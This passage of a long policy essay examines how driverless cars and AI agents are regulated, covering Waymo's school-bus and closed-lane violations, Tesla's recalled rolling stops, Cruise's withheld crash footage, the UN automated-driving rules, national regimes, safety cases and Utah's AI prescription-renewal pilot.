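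The absence of collisions in the closed lanes is weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. The 82% figure doesn't add to that evidence, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

### The school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off.

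By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped took priority. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations during the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

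In November 2026 the federal regulator opened a new inquiry because most of the violations it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to catch the violation. The regulator's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

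At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no. The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

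### The case for the average

A defence of Waymo could well start with those five drivers. People break this law often enough that Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the 2025 recall. The defence argues that traffic rules exist to prevent harm, and that if a fleet does less harm than the drivers it replaces, taking it off the road to punish a harmless breach will get more people hurt. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles on city streets than average human drivers.

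Delay also has victims, although regulators cannot identify them. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, models the effect of allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than people, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more people in nearly all the scenarios, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. The freeway ban may also cause harm, because trips that would have used a freeway now take longer routes on streets with junctions and pedestrians, where there are more crashes per mile.

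I would be easy to overstate what this argument supports.

Waymo's record supports keeping it in service, and California did keep it in service on the streets where that record is strongest. A regulator that can restrict part of a fleet's operational design domain doesn't have to choose between allowing the whole fleet to operate and suspending all of it.

### What the average leaves out

An average can also improve while one group's risk gets worse. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 road users and 2 road workers a year, and a robotaxi fleet that replaced them would injure 20 road users and 6 workers. Total injuries would fall by about 75%, but the workers' risk on the job would triple, though they might be safer driving home. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars endanger road workers more than human drivers do, and human drivers also drive into work zones. But if Waymo's cars did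 pose a greater risk to workers, we couldn't tell from the published injury rate.

Rules also protect people who are not watching. A worker with her back to the traffic relies on drivers to stay out of the closed lane, and a child steps off the kerb because the cars have stopped. A car that stops and then sets off again may be more dangerous to that child than one that never slowed, because the stop suggested it was safe to cross. A machine that breaks such rules could be excellent at avoiding collisions and still make the street harder to use, because people nearby would have to keep checking what it was about to do.

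A fleet's cars can also all repeat the same mistake. If one human driver in a hundred misreads a set of cones, the crew behind them can expect one intruder for every hundred cars, but if a fleet's software misreads them, every car in the fleet may drive through, as seven did on 18 May. Bauranov would therefore judge the industry by "zero repeats" instead of zero crashes. Companies can also update a whole fleet, as Waymo did with more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, whereas no one can update human drivers. This helps only if the fix works, and the closed-lane and school-bus violations both continued after a fix.

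Regulators can also use rule breaches as early warnings. Breaches are far more common than injuries, so counting them can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

### When good drivers break a rule

A machine need not follow the text of every rule in every situation. If a delivery van is parked beside a solid white line in a narrow street, a careful driver waits for a gap and crosses the line to pass it. A car that never crosses solid lines would wait until the van's driver returned, holding up the traffic behind it.

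Traffic law often already includes exceptions for cases where following a rule rigidly would be unreasonable. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line, if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. An engineer who programs a car never to cross the line has left out these exceptions. A police officer's signal also overrides a traffic light, so a car that stops at green because an officer has raised a hand is obeying the law.

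Other conflicts are real. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, the car may be able to make room only by edging over the stop line. Many good drivers would do that, although it is an offence in Britain. A driver might also swerve across a solid line to avoid a child, and no sensible court would object. People make such choices by instinct, but developers have to make them in advance, either explicitly or through the examples they use to train a network.

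When Waymo's cars drove between the cones into closed lanes, they had misread the scene or ranked the wrong hazard first. These errors were not defensible exceptions to the rules, and a human driver who did the same would be no more justified.

### Writing rules that a machine can check

Before a computer can rank rules, somebody has to state them exactly. Researchers often use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the school bus, let b mean that the bus is showing its stop signals and s that the car is stationary. The duty to stay stopped becomes

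always: if b and s, then s until not b

A program can check a recorded drive against this formula and find when any breach occurred. It would detect the cars that moved off too early, but detecting a car that never stopped would need a second formula. It would also have cleared the Waymo of 12 January if it had taken the value of b from the remote assistant's answer.

Many legal phrases need more interpretation than this one. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules into formulas, including the duty to keep a safe distance. German law says that a driver must normally be able to stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly. For a car at speed v with reaction time t and braking rate a, following one at speed u that brakes at rate c, a simple version of the required gap is

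vt + v²/(2a) − u²/(2c)

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the following car takes half a second to react, it needs a gap of 15 metres. If the car in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap rises to about 26 metres. The statute doesn't give the braking rates, so whoever chooses them for the formula also decides what gap the law requires.

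### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to handle conflicts between rules, which they developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning no violation. A rulebook is a set of these rules ranked by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked. One outcome counts as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better.

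Suppose that a cyclist is approaching as the car reaches the parked van.

| Choice | Metres too close to the cyclist | Metres driven over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Cross at once | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Cross after the cyclist has passed | 0 | 20 | 8 |

If the car ranks protecting the cyclist first, staying behind the line second and avoiding delay third, it waits ten minutes. If avoiding delay outranks staying behind the line, the car lets the cyclist pass and then crosses, as a good driver would. But the second ranking would also send the car over the line to save one second behind a slow lorry, because in a strict ranking any breach of a higher rule, however small, outweighs any breach of a lower one. The engineer can fix this by counting delay only behind a stationary obstruction. This brings the rulebook close to the exception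 in the Highway Code, but only because a person saw that the exception was needed.

If the engineer doesn't rank line against delay, the rulebook still rules out crossing at once, because waiting for the cyclist to pass does better on a higher rule, but it doesn't rank the other two options. Censi and colleagues consider this incompleteness useful. They show which rules and priorities a later author can add without overturning earlier ones, so a regulator could in principle set the most important priorities and let manufacturers set the rest.

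Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with public opinion in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They showed people pairs of drives through 92 traffic scenarios and asked which they preferred. Scores on 14 rules predicted most of the preferences, and a rulebook written without seeing the answers predicted them reasonably well. This suggests that a short list of rules can capture much of what people mean by good driving, at least in a limited setting. The majority preference may still be wrong, particularly if the person at risk is a road worker and no road workers were surveyed.

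Uncertainty is harder to deal with. The table treats the outcome of each choice as known, but a real car can only estimate probabilities. If avoiding any chance of hurting someone outranks avoiding any amount of delay, the car can never drive, because every trip carries some risk. Someone has to set a threshold below which the risk no longer blocks the trip, and ranking the rules doesn't determine where that threshold should be.

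Waymo's recalls show why these choices matter. Its engineers had good reason to keep cars from obstructing buses and to keep them clear of freeway hazards. But the school-bus fault arose because the rule about obstructing buses overrode a more important one, and Waymo also lists wrong priorities as one possible cause of the May incursions. A written ranking would let an outside reviewer look for such conflicts before release. The reviewer would also have to test the predictions the ranking relies on, because Waymo's rule about obstructing buses was harmless until a new release changed those predictions.

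### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which a human driver had to supervise, once copied the human habit of rolling through stop signs, at speeds of up to 5.6 mph. It did so only at junctions where every approach had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only if visibility was sufficient and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After two meetings with the federal regulator in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

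Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, which let its cars roll through stop signs. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue. Many drivers also roll through stop signs when a junction is empty. The regulator held that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

The regulator had the better argument. Tesla's conditions were only as reliable as the car's ability to detect a pedestrian, and a full stop helps most when that ability fails. It gives the car another moment to detect the person, and gives the person a clear sign that it is safe to cross. Stopping takes only a few seconds, whereas a car that will not pass a parked van may block the street for as long as the van stays there. Tesla had also decided for itself which part of the law to relax. If a rule is too strict for machines, a developer can present its evidence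 and ask for an exception that applies to everyone and that other road users can learn about.

### Enforcement with no driver to ticket

Police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a drink-driving checkpoint in September 2025. There was no driver to ticket, so they told the company. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit.

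That power matters because ordinary fines have little effect on a company that runs a fleet. Austin's school district issued $300 tickets, and at that rate all 19 violations would have cost Waymo $5,700. A Texas court can suspend the licence of a person convicted twice of passing a school bus, but it would be unfair to count a fleet's violations as if one person had committed them. NHTSA put Waymo's driving in October 2025 at about two million miles a week, roughly what 150 ordinary drivers cover in a year. A regulator can allow for this by looking at the rate of violations and at whether the same violation recurs after the company says it has fixed the problem.

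Officials learn of most of these violations from cameras, bystanders or the company's own records. They can't ride in every car, so a company that hides what its cars have done makes every other rule harder to enforce. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff had shown officials video of the crash that ended before the dragging.

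Cruise disputed this. Lawyers it hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video but had been hampered by a poor internet connection, and that the staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal regulator. Its chief executive resigned within weeks, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

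Because the DMV gave two grounds, it is unclear whether Cruise would have lost its permits over the crash alone. But an official who approves a fleet based on its operating record has to trust the company that keeps the record. Waymo's cars broke rules many more times in 2026, and the DMV left them on the city streets. It has not publicly accused Waymo of concealing any of those violations.

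## What do the laws on driverless vehicles require?

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the company needs a state permit to run cars without drivers. Regulators also have to decide what a company must show before its first car goes into service. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the first worldwide requirements for this.

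The UN rules on automated driving systems consist of two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have much the same technical content but different legal force. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty among countries that mostly use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this second text as a non-binding template, which each country can choose whether to write into its own law.

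Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after the vote.

Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain. These include robotaxis and private cars that drive themselves on the motorway and then hand control back to a human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the drafters had relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and its reports from the road.

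### From application to approval

Suppose the company building the shuttles for the station and the hospital applies for approval under Regulation 185. It describes the system and its operational design domain, then shows the authority how it manages safety from design to retirement.

The authority, or an inspection company acting for it, checks this safety management system. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, the assessor should examine the maker's safety policy, lines of responsibility and ways of involving staff in a culture of safety. Some of these are easier to document than to judge. One proposal for the guidance replaced a sentence that expected companies to actively develop competence with one about the existence and maintenance of training plans. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a plan exists, but a plan can exist and still fail, as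 the one at ConAgra's beef plant did.

Next, the authority examines the maker's tests and the evidence that the maker's simulator is credible. If the authority doubts the evidence, it may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

The results go into the safety case. For the shuttles, the main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk on its route. One branch of the argument might be that a shuttle stops for patients who step into the road. That branch depends on narrower claims, for example that the cameras detect a person on crutches soon enough and that the brakes work on wet tarmac. If nobody on crutches appears in the camera tests, the authority can reject that branch without disputing the rest.

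The authority then runs its own confirmatory tests. According to an explanation proposed by the European Commission in April 2026 and published by UNECE, the choice of scenarios depends on the system's features, its operational design domain and the scenarios in its safety case. The authority may use simulation if the simulator is suitable. Choosing scenarios this way keeps the tests relevant, so a hospital shuttle need not be tested on joining a motorway. But if the maker overlooked a hazard, such as a runaway stretcher trolley, an assessor who works only from the maker's documents won't test for it either.

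After approval, the maker must also monitor its vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each vehicle must record safety data. Draft guidance would make these data retrievable through an interface that meets a public standard, so investigators should not need the maker's private tools.

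Regulators want to learn from near misses as well as crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of possible warning measures, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in an American driving dataset. According to GlobalAutoRegs, given one crash and one normal drive chosen at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead could be used to identify the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision about 83% of the time. The drivers were human, so someone still has to check whether the same measures give warning of a machine's mistakes.

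### Rules without pass marks

An older UN rule shows what the drafters chose not to write. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, which a copy on Lexploria gives as

distance = speed × minimum time gap

At 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second), the required following gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. An inspector can measure this distance on a track, and a car that follows at 20 metres fails.

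By contrast, under the draft of Global Technical Regulation 26, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to relevant objects. Sidley notes that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Two competent assessors could therefore examine the same shuttle and disagree about whether it complies.

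The drafters had good reasons for accepting that risk. Following another car in a lane is one manoeuvre, and a number can describe it fairly well. A shuttle outside a hospital might meet people on crutches, ambulances, ice and much else. Covering all of these would take a very long list of numbers, and the list would fit some designs better than others. Even Regulation 157 does not specify every condition, and for the rest it refers to what a "competent and careful human driver" could do to reduce the risk. Regulation 185 makes this fallback the general standard.

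Several groups welcomed the choice but described it in terms that obscure it. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft's focus on "performance-based requirements". CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) calls the framework outcome-oriented. CLEPA represents European car-parts suppliers, whose experts helped to develop the framework. The rules do require an outcome, but before deployment an authority mostly inspects the maker's management, methods and arguments. The National Academies' committee found this same confusion in the phrase "performance-based".

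### The competent and careful driver

Under Regulation 185, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This driver is hypothetical and can't be tested, so somebody has to specify what the driver would do.

One approach is to compare the driverless car with a model of a reference driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 28 metres to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A driverless car that hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h therefore meets the standard. If the reference driver reacts in three quarters of a second instead, they stop in about 24 metres and avoid the collision, so the same driverless car fails.

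Another approach is to judge how the car behaved before the pedestrian appeared. An examiner might ask why it was doing 50 km/h beside a row of parked vans. At 40 km/h, even the slower reference driver would have stopped within 20 metres. Comparing the car with a reference driver who takes over just as the pedestrian appears can't reveal this mistake, because the speed is fixed by then.

Makers may choose between these approaches or combine them. In May 2026 Britain proposed that each maker should explain how it applies the standard, including any national differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists a later version, which describes the driver as a general point of comparison for any technology and does not presume that one approach is better than another. The choice would depend on the maker's safety concept and how it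 structures its argument.

This flexibility is sensible for a rule that has to cover both valet parking and motorway lorries, and it suits countries that had not settled on one method. But in the example above, a quarter of a second determines whether a collision counts as a failure, and the maker proposes that figure. An authority should agree on the reference driver before it sees the test results, for the same reason that the city in the shuttle example had to fix its pass mark in advance.

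The UN published the full guidance for both rules on 13 November 2026. It covers topics from definitions to monitoring after deployment. UNECE said of an earlier draft that the guidance is meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations, so a manufacturer that departs from one of its examples has not necessarily broken the law.

### Britain's ten principles

Britain intends to use UN type approval and then decide for itself whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives that decision to the transport secretary, who must pay particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, includes a draft of the statement.

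Under the ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, remain under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should improve safety for everyone and interact safely with the emergency services and all road users, especially the most vulnerable. It should drive itself only within its design limits, and its design should take account of where it will operate.

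The Act lets ministers set a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and the draft uses the lower option. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for machines that never get tired, while industry replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. The government expects even the lower option to improve safety, because careful and competent drivers are safer than the average, which includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers.

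It then had to choose between judging how a vehicle drives and judging the results, such as crash rates. In six public workshops, people readily described careful driving in terms of what a driver does, and much less in terms of crash statistics. Officials can also test a vehicle's behaviour before it carries anyone. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs Britain's driving tests, has adapted its examiners' framework to do this.

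The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to provide the evidence for one soon. Collision rates vary by road type, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. Collision data would also come too late for the transport secretary to use when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

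Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the 3/r rule a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A company can't drive that far in Britain before it is allowed to deploy, which supports the government's position.

These reasons are much weaker after deployment. The Act requires an annual report on how self-driving vehicles perform, and if the fleets grew large, there would soon be enough injuries to compare. With a published limit, companies would know in advance what result would make them lose their authorisation. The same government has set a numerical target for British roads as a whole, a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035.

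Judging behaviour also relies on the government's reasoning that if a vehicle behaves like a careful driver, a fleet of them will be as safe as careful drivers. The evidence from Michigan casts doubt on this inference, because Autoware behaved well at crosswalks and badly a little further along the street. To support the inference, the authority has to test many combinations of behaviour and setting, as well as situations that driving examiners don't look for, such as a person trapped under the car.

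Two of the principles address problems in how companies report safety. One is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, since an average can hide such an increase. The other is that comparisons with human drivers should use data representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. That would be a stricter benchmark than the one Waymo uses in America, but companies may struggle to find mileage data for such drivers.

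### Germany and the European Union

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since 2021. The federal motor authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it will operate. The EDGAR trial in Berlin partly rehearsed this second step. *Autonomes Fahren* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out the abilities the law requires of the vehicle.

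Some laws address conflicts between traffic rules, which a human driver resolves by instinct. If a German driverless car can't continue without breaking traffic law, it must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who decides whether to allow them. For example, a car stuck behind a parked van could suggest crossing a solid line.

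To protect the public from the supervisor's mistakes, the law also requires the car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. In Austin, a Waymo drove past a school bus after its remote assistant wrongly said that the bus had no active signals. A duty to refuse helps in such a case only if the car acts on its own camera data when that data contradicts the human.

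Careful legislation has not led to many automated cars on the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for systems that let a driver look away from the road in some conditions, but in early 2026 they announced that they would drop them, citing high costs and weak demand. According to the parliamentary researchers, studies and companies identify the lack of harmonised international rules as the biggest obstacle, because a maker can't recover its costs in Germany alone. Regulation 185 should help harmonise the rules, but it doesn't address weak demand.

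*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the EU's type approval for fully automated vehicles. The regulation covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two points or park themselves in suitable car parks. A 2026 amendment added separate technical specifications for automated parking (EUR-Lex). Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept, a certificate for its safety management system and physical tests. The regulation also has a section on the competence of the assessors.

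The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service and situation. For a robotaxi, this suggests a comparison with human taxi drivers, but there is little public data on them. The definition refers to the overall risk to occupants and other road users, so a fleet that cut total injuries by three quarters but tripled injuries to road workers could satisfy it. That fleet would raise a serious question under the British principles.

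EU approval doesn't let a company run its vehicles wherever it likes, because member states still control how the vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. The Commission also limited approvals to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. It planned to write the rules for unlimited production by July 2024, but the limit still applied when the parliamentary researchers finished their paper in May 2026.

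### The United States and China

The United States has no federal standard for automated driving, so no American authority has to approve a driverless car under one. Manufacturers self-certify only to the ordinary safety standards, which federal law requires to be specific and objective. A duty to be as safe as a careful driver would be hard to write in that form. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into federal regulation, although American officials helped draft it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that treaty members should begin their own process for adopting such a rule, and give a written reason if they can't adopt it.

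NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on 15 possible chapters, including safety management systems, safety cases, work zones and what a car does after a crash. The work-zone chapter would cover the problem Waymo's cars had with closed lanes, and the post-crash chapter would cover the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. The agency plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and to take comments until at least July 2027. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no law, though NHTSA can still order a recall if it finds a defect.

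If a vehicle can't meet an existing standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, its maker must get an exemption from federal officials in advance. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on how it should handle exemptions for commercial deployment. States can add conditions, as California does with its permits. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, is intended to replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

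China is adopting a stricter version of the UN template. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft with additional, more detailed provisions, according to UNECE. The 1998 treaty allows this. China's approvals so far have been narrow. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved two models that can drive themselves while a driver stands by. Both are restricted to designated roads, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

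| Rules | Who decides before driverless use | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | A competent and careful human driver |
| Britain | An approval authority, then the transport secretary | Careful and competent human drivers, judged mainly by behaviour |
| Germany | The federal motor authority, then a state authority | A list of required abilities, and a suitable area |
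| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority, with each state controlling operation | No more overall risk than a comparable vehicle with a human driver |
| United States | The maker, with permits in some states | No federal standard for automated driving |

### Safety cases in practice

Most of these systems, including the voluntary American one, now involve a safety case. Koopman, who argued that a driving test alone can't justify deployment, led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, which the standards body UL first published in 2020. It lists topics that the safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, but it doesn't prescribe any technology or set pass marks or an acceptable level of risk. It also requires an independent assessment and calls for indicators that will show, once the product is in use, whether the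 safety case's claims are still true.

The American company Aurora did not need any federal official to accept its safety case before running driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston. It announced in April 2025 that the case was complete, and began running the lorries soon afterwards. Within weeks their manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its system did not need one.

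*AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, warns that a full safety case may be impractical for a regulator to scrutinise, and proposes giving the regulator a summary report. A summary is easier to read, but the maker chooses what to include.

Doubt also adds up over a long argument. Say a conclusion needs four claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. The assessor can still be 95% sure of the conclusion if the claims would all fail in the same situation, but may be only 80% sure if each would fail in a different one. With 20 such claims, confidence in the conclusion could in principle fall to zero, even though each claim looks sound on its own.

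The worst danger with a safety case is that the people writing it already know what it must conclude. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work had missed the danger and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. About 40% of the hazards were still open when BAE handed over the work, and about 30% were unclassified. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this failure, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence.

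Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests have the same weakness, though it is less visible. Volkswagen's engineers also knew the result they needed, and they could see from the published test how to get it. A safety case at least states its assumptions, so critics can challenge them. It can combine track results, simulation, engineering analysis and operating records, none of which is enough alone, and it can fit a design that did not exist when officials wrote the law. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the equipment write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger.

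The defenders are right about the format, but they assume an assessor with the skill, time and data to be a real critic. The UN rules don't guarantee such an assessor everywhere. When Switzerland asked whether countries that receive an approval must also meet the requirements on an authority's competence, Britain's representative answered that only the authority that grants it must. The other countries then depend on that authority's judgement. A carmaker has a reason to apply where assessors ask fewer questions, just as New Zealand's developers built where the council was lenient.

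Authorities could make the arrangement safer without returning to a fixed list of tests for everything. They could require the raw data behind any claim and choose some confirmatory scenarios that are not in the manufacturer's safety case. They could also share what they learn. In September 2026 the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which might let authorities in every country test for a fault found in one. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, presents the rules as a beginning, with the true test to come from operating experience.

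GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Britain wants to consider what a vehicle should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut. The advocacy group Sentient Futures has asked for animals to count as road users. Some experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and they agreed to look at the proposal again.

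Japan has pointed out that safety cases are harder to make for some newer cars, which use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions. When a car has separate components, its maker can argue that one detects the pedestrian and another applies the brakes, and support each claim with its own tests. A single model can't be divided this way, and Japan warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce its decisions or find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes identifying the problems before deciding whether such cars need their own requirements. Meanwhile, an authority that receives an application for one has to decide how much testing to accept in place of an explanation.

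## How can software agents be tested before they act alone?

A software agent built on a general-purpose model receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out through other programs. It might answer a complaint, change a customer database and pay a supplier in the same afternoon, whereas a car that runs on a single AI model only has to drive.

The operational design domain of such an agent is hard to define. An agent that reads a company's email can receive any text, including messages meant to mislead it. Its developer may also sell the same model for thousands of uses and cannot test them all. An approver can get further by assessing each deployment separately, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and human supervisors. A company might limit a purchasing agent to ten suppliers and £500 an order, and ordinary software can enforce both limits whatever the model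 does.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial of this kind with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

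The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original and the drug is on an agreed list. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In return for these limits, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals. Utah thus relies on supervised evidence of the AI's performance instead of requiring a licensed person to make these decisions.

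To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the case fits clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the AI must pass it to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

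Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, but a bigger problem is that it tested urgent care rather than prescription renewal. Urgent-care patients have a complaint to describe, whereas someone renewing a blood pressure tablet may feel well while the drug is damaging their kidneys.

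The agreement phases out doctors' review. Utah has since approved a similar arrangement for Nolla Health, whose AI issues first prescriptions for mild acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments.

| Phase | Doctronic's original terms | Nolla Health's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal before issue, for 250 patients | A doctor approves each prescription before issue, for 100 patients |
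| 2 | A doctor reviews every decision afterwards, for 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase two. This prevents hundreds of easy renewals for hay fever tablets from counting as evidence about heart drugs. The groups may still be too broad. Doctronic's original list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a powerful blood thinner, so if the groups follow those classes, 250 renewals of aspirin could meet the requirement for both.

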